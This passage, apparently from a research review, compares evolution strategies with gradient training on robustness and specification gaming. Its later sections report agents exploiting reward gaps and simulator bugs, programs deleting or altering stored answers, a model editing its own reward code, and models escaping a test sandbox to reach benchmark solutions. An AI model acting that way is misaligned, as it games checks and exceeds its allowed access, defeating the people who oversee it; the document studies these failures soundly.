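In another, a row of small peaks stands in the way of the highest scores. With σ = 0.16, the ES passed over them and reached the top. With σ = 0.048, it moved from peak to peak and got stuck on the last one. With σ = 0.002, it stayed on the first peak, as finite differences did. A preference for flat regions can therefore help or hurt, depending on the problem.

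### The humanoid test

Lehman and colleagues then tested networks with about 167,000 weights that controlled a simulated humanoid. They took ten networks each from the ES, a genetic algorithm (GA) and TRPO, all scoring about 6,000 points, so differences in skill should not affect the comparison. They tested each network as follows:

1. They measured its average score over 1,000 episodes.
2. They made 1,000 copies, added random noise to every weight, and ran each copy for 100 episodes.
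3. They divided the median copy's score by the original score. A result of 0.5 means that the typical copy did half as well as the original.

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, the same as in the ES's training. The GA had used mutations about nine times smaller in training, because larger ones too often ruined the network. Its networks were therefore also tested with noise of that smaller size.

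The ES networks were significantly more robust than those from TRPO or the GA (p < 0.01). The paper charts the robustness scores without giving the numbers. If the test compared ten ES scores with ten from another method, that p-value means the ES network was more robust in at least about 80 of the 100 possible pairs. The p-value shows that the difference was consistent, but not how large it was.

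The GA is a useful control because it makes the same kind of random changes as the ES but does not optimise the average performance of the changed copies. Its networks were less robust than TRPO's, even with the smaller noise, so random mutation alone does not produce robustness. Lehman and colleagues did not explain why TRPO's networks were more robust than the GA's.

The test favoured the ES because it used exactly the noise the ES had trained with. It also did not adjust for the size of the weights, and the same noise changes a large weight proportionally less. The ES's optimizer could move each weight by up to about 1 over its 100 updates, while 1,000 of the GA's mutations would typically move a weight by a total of about 0.07. Larger weights might therefore explain part of the ES's advantage over the GA.

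A broader test on Atari did not confirm the result. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) compared networks from seven algorithms on 13 games, with three runs per game. Networks from A2C and IMPALA, two policy-gradient methods, tolerated weight noise best, though the pattern varied between games. The researchers had expected the evolved networks to do so. They added noise only to the layers that process the image and did not match the networks' scores beforehand, so this comparison is less controlled than the humanoid one.

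### Survival of the flattest

Biologists knew of a similar effect from Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. In 2001, Wilke and colleagues used it to test whether a less fit organism can beat a fitter one when mutations are common. According to *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, they took pairs of programs with a common ancestor, one adapted to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one. The program adapted to the low rate was fitter, but as the mutation rate rose, the program adapted to the high rate always won.

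For example, a program that makes six copies of itself, five of which still work after mutation, leaves more working descendants than a faster program that makes ten copies, three of which still work. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* recounts how researchers later extended these experiments to viruses that infect bacteria. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, neural networks that copied themselves at a high mutation rate also evolved so that fewer mutations were lethal.

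Below a critical mutation rate, fitter but more fragile organisms outcompete more robust ones. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* shows that this threshold also depends on population size. The GA's poor result on the humanoid fits this pattern, because its mutations were small. In an ES, σ corresponds to the mutation rate.

### How strongly does an evolution strategy prefer flat regions?

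For small σ, the smoothed loss of a network is approximately

L(θ) + (σ²/2) C(θ)

where L is the ordinary loss and C is the total curvature, the sum of the curvatures along every weight. Minimising the smoothed loss therefore also penalises curvature. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, proved that a method that tests one noise vector and its negative, in effect an ES with two copies, ends up close to the flattest of the best solutions. The proof requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks generally do not have.

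One of their examples is a network that multiplies its input by y and then by z, where the correct product of the two weights is 1. With the loss (yz − 1)²/2, the total curvature at any perfect solution is y² + z². It is 2 when both weights are 1, and about 100 when they are 10 and 0.1. With σ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.01 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so an ES drifts towards equal weights. Gradient descent leaves the balance between them almost unchanged.

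Both solutions give the same output for every input. A flatter network can therefore tolerate more damage to its weights without handling noisy inputs any better.

The penalty grows with the square of σ, so the 0.02 used for the humanoid penalises the same curvature 400 times as strongly as the 0.001 used for language models. A small population also makes the effect harder to find, because the preference for flatness is a small part of a noisy estimate. The humanoid ES used 10,000 episodes per update, while the language-model ES usually uses 30 copies.

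In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the two-copy method found flatter solutions than gradient descent on simple classifiers with 10,000 weights. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million weights, both methods moved to flatter solutions, but gradient descent's were usually flatter. Gradient descent also reached a lower training loss. The curvature of this kind of loss tends to shrink as the loss approaches zero, so gradient descent may have found flatter solutions only because it fit the training data better.

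### Networks with most of their weights removed

Lange and Sprekeler (2023), in *Lottery Tickets in Evolutionary Optimization*, compared evolution strategies with gradient descent on networks with fewer and fewer weights. They trained a network, removed a fifth of its weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained it again. After about 20 rounds, only 1% to 2% of the weights remained.

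One study measured flatness on handwritten digits by adding noise in random directions and fitting a curve to the change in test loss. As the networks became sparser, the gradient-trained ones quickly became sharper, while those trained with augmented random search, a simple ES, did so much more slowly.

Across 12 control and image tasks, evolution strategies also tended to perform better than gradient descent on very sparse networks. This comparison is less controlled because the two methods used different rules for removing weights. Lange and Sprekeler removed the smallest weights for gradient descent, but for the ES they removed the weights that were smallest relative to their learned noise levels. Within ES, this second rule worked better than removing weights by size. The networks were retrained after each removal, so the results measure how well sparse networks learn and don't test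 whether a finished network survives damage.

On the digits, accuracy dropped sharply when Lange and Sprekeler interpolated linearly between the weights of an evolved network and those of a gradient-trained one. Interpolating between ES and GRPO language models caused no such drop, probably because they had started from the same pretrained weights. The gradient-trained digit networks also had larger weights, which may explain part of the drop and makes a comparison of flatness harder to interpret.

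### Are evolved language models flat or sharp?

In *ESSAM*, Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite view, that standard ES finds sharp, brittle solutions that fail on new maths problems. They add a step to each update that moves the weights to a nearby test point, chosen to reveal sharpness, and estimates the direction of improvement from there. On GSM8K, this raised average accuracy across seven models from 75.97% to 78.27%. They report 77.72% for PPO and 78.34% for GRPO.

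Better accuracy is only indirect evidence about sharpness. The extra step also requires a second round of scoring, so ESSAM may have used more computation per update. *SharpZO* (2025) adds a similar correction to CMA-ES for models that handle both images and text, which suggests that other researchers also find ES's natural tendency toward flatness too weak.

The results conflict less if flatness depends on the direction and size of the change to the weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that gradient-trained models are very flat in random directions. They estimated with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions left the safety score of a seven-billion-weight Qwen model unchanged at σ = 0.01, ten times the usual ES noise. But a short move in the worst direction they found destroyed all the model's abilities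 that they tested.

Robustness also differs between abilities. In some models, coding was more fragile than general language skills. Larger noise consistently lowered the Sudoku scores of Dailey and colleagues' ES-trained model, so a newly learned skill can be fragile in a model that is otherwise robust.

The size of the test noise varies between studies. Zhang and colleagues used 0.0001 per weight, while Lange and Sprekeler went up to 1. One network's performance can drop sharply under small weight changes but decline slowly after that, while another's can hold steady under small changes and then fall sharply under larger ones, so tests at such different scales may rank the same two networks differently.

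### Gradient methods that look for flat regions

Gradient descent can also seek flat regions deliberately. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes a short step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ + ρ g/|g|)

where g is the gradient at θ and ρ is the length of the test step. This targets a nearly worst-case change, while an ES targets the average random change.

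Chen and colleagues also trained with a gradient method, GO, that replaces SAM's test step with random noise:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ + σε)

On average, this follows the gradient of the same smoothed objective as an ES, but uses backpropagation. A language model with 127 million weights, pretrained this way at σ = 0.01, tolerated random weight noise much better than a normally trained model. It also lost less of its ability in later fine-tuning than models trained with SAM or with a method that randomly disturbs the network's signals. Robustness to weight noise therefore comes from the objective and does not require evolution.

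Flatness-seeking methods can also improve ordinary accuracy. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 0.5% over full fine-tuning on a set of language tests with RoBERTa-large.

### Noisy inputs

Robustness to weight noise may also help with input noise. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Changing the weights by D changes the result by Dx, and changing the input by d changes it by Wd. If Dx equals Wd, both changes have the same effect on the later layers. But an ES also perturbs the later layers, and noise from a faulty sensor may differ in size and pattern from the noise used in training. Lehman and colleagues left the question open.

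The Atari study by Such and colleagues tested robustness to noise by adding increasing amounts of it to the screen images. Networks from the ES, the GA, A2C and IMPALA lost a smaller share of their scores than networks from DQN and two of its variants. The difference was therefore between methods that learn a policy directly and methods that learn to predict rewards, not between evolution and gradient descent. The DQN family also scored higher before the noise was added, so its scores had more room to fall.

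Evolved robots tolerated noise in their actions only when it was small. Tolerance of one kind of disturbance can be a poor guide to tolerance of another, as results from a gradient-trained robot illustrate. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested PPO on the half-cheetah with noise of 0.10 and 0.15 in either its observations or its actions. Noisy observations caused large losses at both levels, while noisy actions did less harm. However, PPO already randomises its actions to explore, and equal amounts of noise are not necessarily equally severe.

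### Adversarial examples

Attacks on game-playing networks have mostly targeted gradient-trained ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) attacked DQN, TRPO and A3C on four Atari games. All three were vulnerable, though TRPO and A3C somewhat less so. Images altered to fool one network could fool networks trained with a different algorithm. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) attacked DQN, PPO, A2C and a related method on six games. Neither study included an evolved network.

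Resistance to random noise doesn't reliably predict resistance to adversarial attacks. In *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022), PPO networks withstood random changes to the screen, but changes crafted to make them fail almost disabled them.

Qiu and colleagues nevertheless write that language models trained with an ES should be more robust to adversarial attacks because they tolerate noise in their weights. They do not report an attack in support of this, and instead cite Chen and colleagues, whose argument is theoretical. It considers a model whose weights receive fresh random noise of scale σ each time it runs. If the model behaves safely with probability p, then after an attacker swaps some words, this probability is at least about

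Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − c/σ)

Here c is the total distance between the old and new words, measured in the first layer's outputs, and Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x. Chen and colleagues call the argument heuristic because it covers only the first layer and small local changes.

With p = 90% and σ = 0.003, a change of 0.003 lowers the guaranteed safety to 61%, and one of 0.006 lowers it to 24%. At the usual ES noise of 0.001, the guarantee falls three times as fast. Chen and colleagues found that only a small fraction of word swaps are close enough to have a negligible effect, such as swapping a word for the same word with a space in front of it. Real attacks can make much larger changes than these.

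## What reward bugs have evolved and gradient-trained agents exploited?

Evolved and gradient-trained agents have both exploited gaps in the reward, bugs in a simulator or game, and errors in a learned model. The documented cases do not show which method does this more often, because researchers collected them for being surprising and did not count the runs without exploits.

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what its designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who copies someone else's homework and gets the marks without learning anything. They blame the task description rather than the algorithm, which did what it was rewarded for.

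### Gaps in the reward

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, along with the small neural networks that controlled their joints. He wanted the creatures to walk, so he scored each one by its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. The creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Lehman, Clune and colleagues report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

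Fixing one reward bug can create another. Peter Krcah evolved similar creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the maximum height of their centre of gravity. Some became tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Scores rose almost tenfold without any real jumping.

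A gradient-trained robot arm exploited its reward in much the same way. Krakovna and colleagues describe a task in which the arm had to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. This reward and Krcah's second one both used the height of one part of an object as a proxy for lifting the whole object, and in both cases turning the object upside down was easier.

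The best-known gradient-trained case is described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), where an agent was trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress in the race. The agent circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

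*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar exploit in the battle game StarCraft II. The reward counted damage to enemy health and shields, but some enemies' shields grow back. The agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing off the enemy.

### Bugs in the simulator or game

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the cable that stops an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The software set the pressure on two drums attached to the cable, and solutions scored better when they put less stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions created a force that would have torn a real aircraft apart. The number was too large for the computer to store, so it rolled over to zero,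 and the simulator sometimes recorded no force.

Sims's creatures also exploited errors in their simulated physics. The simulator calculated movement in short steps, and its errors built up when a body part moved very fast. Some swimming creatures twitched small parts quickly and gained energy from these errors. Some jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

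Agents can also exploit bugs in an opponent's software. In a student competition at the University of Texas in 1997, programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, could choose squares extremely far away. Many opponents stored a board big enough to include every move, so when the network opened with a very distant square, they ran out of memory, crashed and lost.

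Gradient-trained agents have exploited the same kinds of bugs. Dharna and colleagues describe a game of hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo simulator in which agents could push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. Seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle to send them through the wall, where the seekers could not use them.

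An agent learned to play Minecraft first from videos of human players and then from rewards for obtaining items. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the window quickly enough, the item appears, though the player hasn't made it and can't use it. The agent collected rewards for a crafting table this way, but without a real one it could not make the tools that require it. A version trained only on the first few minutes of human games did not exploit the bug, possibly because it had a stronger habit of making basic items properly.

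### The Q\*bert bug

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops between platforms to complete a level while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained networks to play it with their canonical ES and saw two unusual strategies.

In the first, the agent gathers some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it, then jumps off the platform. The enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but the kill brings enough points to earn another, so it can repeat the cycle.

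Lehman and colleagues explain this strategy differently, although Chrabaszcz was one of their co-authors. They say a known bug stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life. The agent would then be exploiting a bug, whereas losing a life and earning it back would exploit a gap in the reward.

The second strategy clearly depends on a bug. The agent completes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms start to blink, the game does not advance to the second level, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the episode's time limit. The previous record for a trained agent was about 24,000. The game's own counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know what caused the bug. The game's original developers were unaware of it, but they had worked on a different version.

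The network could not trigger the bug reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same weights in 30 episodes with different starting conditions, and 22 of the episodes ended with a low score. The other eight account for nearly all of the network's average score of about 263,000.

The canonical ES weights its copies by rank, which limits how strongly such a bug can shape a network. By its formula, the best copy gets about 8% of the total weight, whether it won by ten points or by 900,000. An ES that used raw scores would move much more sharply towards a copy that had found the bug.

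Gradient methods on Atari sometimes clip rewards, so that a very large reward counts no more than a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not, and they think this made their agents favour large rewards over the main aim of the game. In Space Invaders, their best agent hit the valuable mother ship every time it appeared. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where enemies appear to collect points for killing them, but it could not tell when the invincibility wore off. A gradient-trained agent with clipped rewards might ignore such opportunities because of the clipping rather than because it was trained by gradient descent.

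### Errors in a learned model

A world model is a network that predicts what a game will do next, so that an agent can practise without the real game. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one by gradient descent on 10,000 episodes of random play in a level of Doom where the player dodges fireballs. They used CMA-ES to evolve a small controller with 1,088 weights inside the model. The controller's score was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100.

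In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing during some episodes. When a fireball started to form, the controller moved to make it disappear. These tricks do not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber say such tricks are easy to find because the controller received the model's internal state as an input, much like reading a game's memory, and because the model was unreliable in situations unlike its training data.

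To fix this, they added noise. The model predicts a range of possible next moments, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. The table shows the average number of steps the controller survived after training at each temperature.

| Temperature | Inside the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
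| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the real game than in the model. Higher temperatures added noise that made the model too hard to learn from.

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the controller did, so almost any controller would have scored close to the maximum. The low-temperature results in the table therefore reflect two problems: some controllers exploited the model by learning to prevent fireballs, and at 0.10 the model had stopped producing them.

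Gradient-trained agents have exploited learned models of the reward. In one experiment, people compared short videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and a network learned from their choices how to score the hand. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

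A team at OpenAI trained a GPT language model to write text that a learned reward model would rate as positive. The language model began turning every story into a wedding party, regardless of how the story started. Paul Christiano, who worked on the project, suggests that the reward model gave weddings more confident positive ratings than other happy events.

Selection can also exploit errors in a learned judge. Rainbow Teaming used MAP-Elites to evolve prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, and a classifier scored the answers. The prompts became so strange that the classifier marked safe answers as unsafe, and the collection filled with prompts that did not work. Rainbow Teaming evolved text rather than network weights, but the failure was the same as the wedding writer's.

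### Stealing or deleting the answers

Programs that can run code can also interfere with the scoring. GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolution, scored its candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that candidate and all the others.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch combines selection with a gradient-trained language model, which writes new versions of the best programs so far. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed that answer to one easier to match.

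Gradient-trained language models have also sought out stored answers. *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad* recounts an OpenAI test of two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit real security flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such requests. The models broke out of the isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reached the benchmark's solutions. This happened in testing, not training, so it doesn't show that a faulty training reward taught them to do it.

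In an earlier experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to the code that set its reward. It sometimes edited the code, although it had not been trained to do so.

Reinforcement learning does not always produce cheating, even when there are many ways to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize cheating from one problem to another. In separate tests with supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized cheating much more readily.

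### What can the collections show?

One well-documented case is enough to show that a method can exploit a certain kind of flaw, but even a long list of cases doesn't show how often this happens unless we also know how many experiments were run. If evolution had produced 20 known exploits in 1,000 experiments and gradient descent 20 in 100,000, evolution's rate would be a hundred times higher.

Nobody knows how many experiments these collections were drawn from. Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution mailing lists for stories and picked 32 from 90 submissions. Dharna and colleagues present 26, and Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 by 2020 from older lists and volunteers. A master list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, includes only clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. Many cases also go unreported, because researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and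 publish only the final result.

The evolved and gradient-trained agents also faced different tasks. Several of the evolved cases come from the 1990s, when researchers often wrote their own simulators, and some of those simulators let evolution change an agent's body. A gradient-trained humanoid with a fixed body cannot grow taller to fall further. Most of the gradient-trained cases come from commercial games or widely used simulators, which have different bugs.

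Dharna and colleagues argue that specification gaming is not specific to one algorithm, because different methods have found similar exploits. Their example of reinforcement learning later producing close relatives of Sims's falling creatures is weaker than it seems, because the work they cite used an evolution strategy by the definition used here. David Ha's *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018) trained bodies and networks by scoring 192 random variations at a time and shifting their average towards the better ones, which Ha calls a policy-gradient method.

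The other example is a pair of robots that moved without using their feet. MAP-Elites produced a six-legged robot that walked upside down on its elbows, and a later method, a hybrid of policy gradients and a search for varied behaviour, produced a humanoid that slid along on its hips. The flipped block and Krcah's pole are better evidence for the argument, because the block came from gradient-based training and the pole from evolution.

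The strength of a training algorithm may matter more than whether it uses evolution or gradient descent. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. This seems to have happened in NetHack, a dungeon game in which a gradient-trained agent had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent stayed on the first level, killed a yellow mold and ate it, which made it hallucinate. Every monster then kept changing its appearance at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success. It did so 40% of the time, using a trick that earlier algorithms had not found.

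None of the three types of flaw is therefore specific to one method. The learned world model comes closest to an exception, since the only agent that exploits one in Dharna and colleagues' collection is Ha and Schmidhuber's evolved controller. But the model failed because it was wrong about situations missing from its training data, and any method that searches for high scores could find those situations. Finding out whether evolution or gradient descent exploits flaws more often requires experiments that give both the same flawed reward.

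## Given the same flawed reward, which method exploits it more?

Two experiments each compared an evolution strategy (ES) with a gradient method, using the same flawed reward for both, and their results conflict. With simulated walking robots, the ES exploited a bonus that helped PPO learn to walk. With a language model that earned reward for short answers, GRPO sometimes produced nonsense and the ES did not. Both experiments are small, and neither isolates the cause of the difference between methods.

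### A bonus for staying upright

Designers of walking tasks often add a bonus for staying upright to the reward for moving forward. The bonus helps because a robot that keeps falling has little chance to learn to walk, but staying upright is not the goal. To test how the bonus affects different algorithms, Milano and Nolfi trained OpenAI ES, PPO, TD3 and SAC with and without it, ten times each, and measured how far the robots travelled. The table shows the results for a hopper and a two-legged walker.

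| Algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| ES | Learned to walk | Stood still |
| PPO | Fell after a few steps | Did better |
| TD3 | Failed on the walker and in some hopper runs | Did better |
| SAC | Learned to walk in most runs | About the same on average, with less variation |

In the third, harder task, a two-legged robot had to cross an obstacle course. All four algorithms learned to walk without the bonus, and their robots travelled less far with it, so the bonus can mislead gradient methods too. Milano and Nolfi conclude that the bonus helps algorithms that cannot learn to walk without it and harms those that can. On this view, PPO did better with the bonus on the two easier robots because it could not learn to walk without one, so those gains don't show that PPO is less prone to exploiting a flawed reward.

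Standing still is also a poor way to exploit this kind of reward. Suppose a robot earns one point per step for being upright and two more for moving at full speed, over 1,000 steps. Standing still earns 1,000 points, walking at full speed earns 3,000, and lunging forward and falling after 100 steps earns at most 300. A robot that has learned to stand scores lower when it first tries to walk, so it can get stuck standing. The ES failed here because it did not find the highest score, whereas many other exploits come from finding a very high score that the designer did not expect.

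Other evolution strategies have given mixed results. Robots trained with augmented random search also stood still to collect a similar bonus. But the ES of Salimans and colleagues taught MuJoCo's hopper and walker to walk, even though the standard rewards for both include such a bonus. It learned much more slowly than TRPO on both robots. Milano and Nolfi gave the ES and PPO the same number of steps, so some of their standing robots might have walked with more training.

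The ES network also had only 64 hidden units, while the PPO network had two layers of 256, and the settings for the two methods came from different sources. These differences make the comparison with PPO less reliable, but they cannot explain why the same ES walked without the bonus and stood still with it.

### A reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give concise answers. For each question they wrote the shortest correct answer, such as "8" for 3 + 5, and used this reward:

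R = −|length of the model's answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

The reward compares only the number of characters, so "8", "4" and "#" all earn the maximum for 3 + 5. Qiu and colleagues trained the model on two questions and tested it on eight others, such as what the capital of France is, sampling 20 answers to each.

They trained four models at each setting, for 1,000 iterations. Both methods generated 30 answers per question at each iteration. GRPO could also include a penalty, with strength β, for KL divergence from the original model, but the ES had no such penalty. The table shows the settings whose average reward was above 0.85, with standard deviations between runs.

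| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Hacked the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

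With a weak penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. ES did not, and it reached a similar reward with a lower KL divergence. This lower divergence is not a general advantage of ES, since Hoy and colleagues found larger shifts under ES on tasks not used in training.

The averages leave out every run that hacked the reward, so the first two rows compare the ES only with GRPO runs that didn't hack it. The excluded runs may have had higher KL divergence, and higher rewards because their answers were short. Leaving them out may explain why GRPO's KL divergence appears lowest with no penalty.

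A reward of 1 means that every answer had exactly the right length, and 0 means an error of 2,000 characters, so even the best average, 0.919, corresponds to an error of about 160 characters. The ES models were still some way from the maximum reward, and they might have begun to produce nonsense too if further training had brought them closer to it.

Four runs per setting are also very few. Even if the ES hacked the reward in none of its eight runs in the table, its true rate could be as high as 31% (95% confidence limit). The strength of the comparison depends on how often GRPO hacked the reward. If it did so in two of its eight runs with little or no penalty, a gap at least that large in the ES's favour would arise by chance about 23% of the time. If it did so in four of the eight, the figure would be about 4%. The forum post *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, which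 summarises the first version of the paper, mentions a couple of bad answers from the ES, though far fewer than from GRPO.

A modest KL penalty was enough to stop the hacking. With β at 0.0167, GRPO reached a reward of 0.911, close to the best ES result. Qiu and colleagues say that the right penalty probably differs between problems and takes a long search to find. At the two lowest learning rates they tried, GRPO's rewards stayed close to the original model's, so it avoided hacking mainly by learning very little.

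### Does an evolution strategy average exploits away?

Qiu and colleagues suggest that an ES resists exploits because nearby networks must score well too. If an exploit works only with very precise weights, most perturbed copies lose it and the average score stays low. For example, if an exploit is a bell-shaped peak whose width equals σ in ten directions, smoothing divides its height by √2 for each direction, leaving about 3% of the original height.

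One commenter on the forum post pointed out that a single lucky copy could still pull the ES towards an exploit if its reward were large enough. Converting rewards to z-scores limits this effect. With 30 copies, one outlier can have a z-score of at most √29, or about 5.4, however large its reward. In the settings used for concise answers, even this maximum score moves the central network only 9% of the way to the lucky copy. The next 30 copies will probably miss the exploit if it requires a precise combination of changes, but if it covers a broad region, the small move makes it easier to find again.

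The best independent evidence that exploits can be narrow comes from a gradient method. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that similar answers usually deserve similar rewards. If the reward changes sharply between two nearly identical answers, the reward for one of them is probably wrong. They prove a version of this for continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, but the proof does not cover text.

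To keep the model in flatter regions, they subtract a penalty from the reward objective J:

J(θ) − γ|∇J(θ)|²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty on steep slopes. They tested this on the GSM8K maths problems, using a small language model as the judge. Without the penalty, Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Its score from the judge rose while its true accuracy collapsed, and the slope became steeper as this happened. The table shows true accuracy after training.

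| Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Slope penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

These results support the claim that favouring flat regions can reduce exploitation, and they show that gradient descent can do this without selection. The experiment included no ES, and its penalty differs from ES smoothing, so it cannot show how much an ES would have exploited the judge's mistakes.

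*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) uses a similar idea, training safety behaviour with random weight changes so that later tampering does less damage. Protecting good behaviour from tampering is a different problem from avoiding bad behaviour during training.

It is less clear that nonsense answers form a narrow peak. Many different meaningless strings have the right length, so a slightly altered model could switch from one to another and keep its reward. Results from another flawed reward suggest that GRPO can settle into short, empty answers quite easily. *LIFT* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on a reward that checked surface features of the text but not whether the response addressed the prompt. The median response shrank from 114 words to 18 over 390 steps. By then, 38% of responses to held-out prompts had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8. No one tested whether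 this behaviour would survive random changes to the weights.

Commenters on the forum post objected that an ES with small noise should find the same exploits as other methods. They argued that larger noise would help only if exploits were narrower than intended solutions, and that a reward function does not distinguish between the two. One commenter suggested testing the explanation directly by measuring how the reward falls as noise is added around hacked solutions.

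### Does action noise find more exploits?

Qiu and colleagues also propose that GRPO finds more exploits because it samples each word at random. Suppose that at each of 200 words, the model has a 0.1% chance of producing an odd symbol that ends the answer early. One answer then has an 18% chance of containing the symbol, and at least one answer in a group of 30 will almost certainly contain it. If the shorter answer earns more reward, GRPO makes that symbol more probable.

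The ES copies always chose their most probable next word, so they could produce the odd symbol only if a weight change made it the top choice. This could explain the result without any difference between broad and narrow peaks. Qiu and colleagues changed both the training method and the way the model chose words, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Running ES with copies that sample their words would be a useful control.

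Action noise affects the robots differently because standing still requires hundreds of steady actions, and PPO's large random movements can make the robot fall. Noise may therefore help an agent discover an exploit that needs one unusual action but hinder an exploit that needs consistent behaviour.

TD3 is a problem for this explanation. It trains a network that always gives the same action in the same situation, yet it benefited from the upright bonus, as PPO did. Milano and Nolfi suggest that how an algorithm explores also matters, as well as whether its final behaviour is random.

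### Could the breadth of the exploit explain both results?

An ES may avoid exploits on narrow peaks but favor those on broad ones, which could explain both experiments. Standing still probably occupies a broad peak, because a slightly altered network can still hold a robot upright, while a walking gait depends on precise timing and may fail after the same change.

The walking reward shows how this could happen. Suppose 95% of the altered copies of a standing robot still stand and earn 1,000 points, while the rest fall and earn 100, for an average of 955. If only 25% of the altered copies of a walking robot still walk and earn 3,000, and the rest fall and earn 100, their average is 825. The ES would then prefer standing, even though a robot that walks earns three times as much as one that stands.

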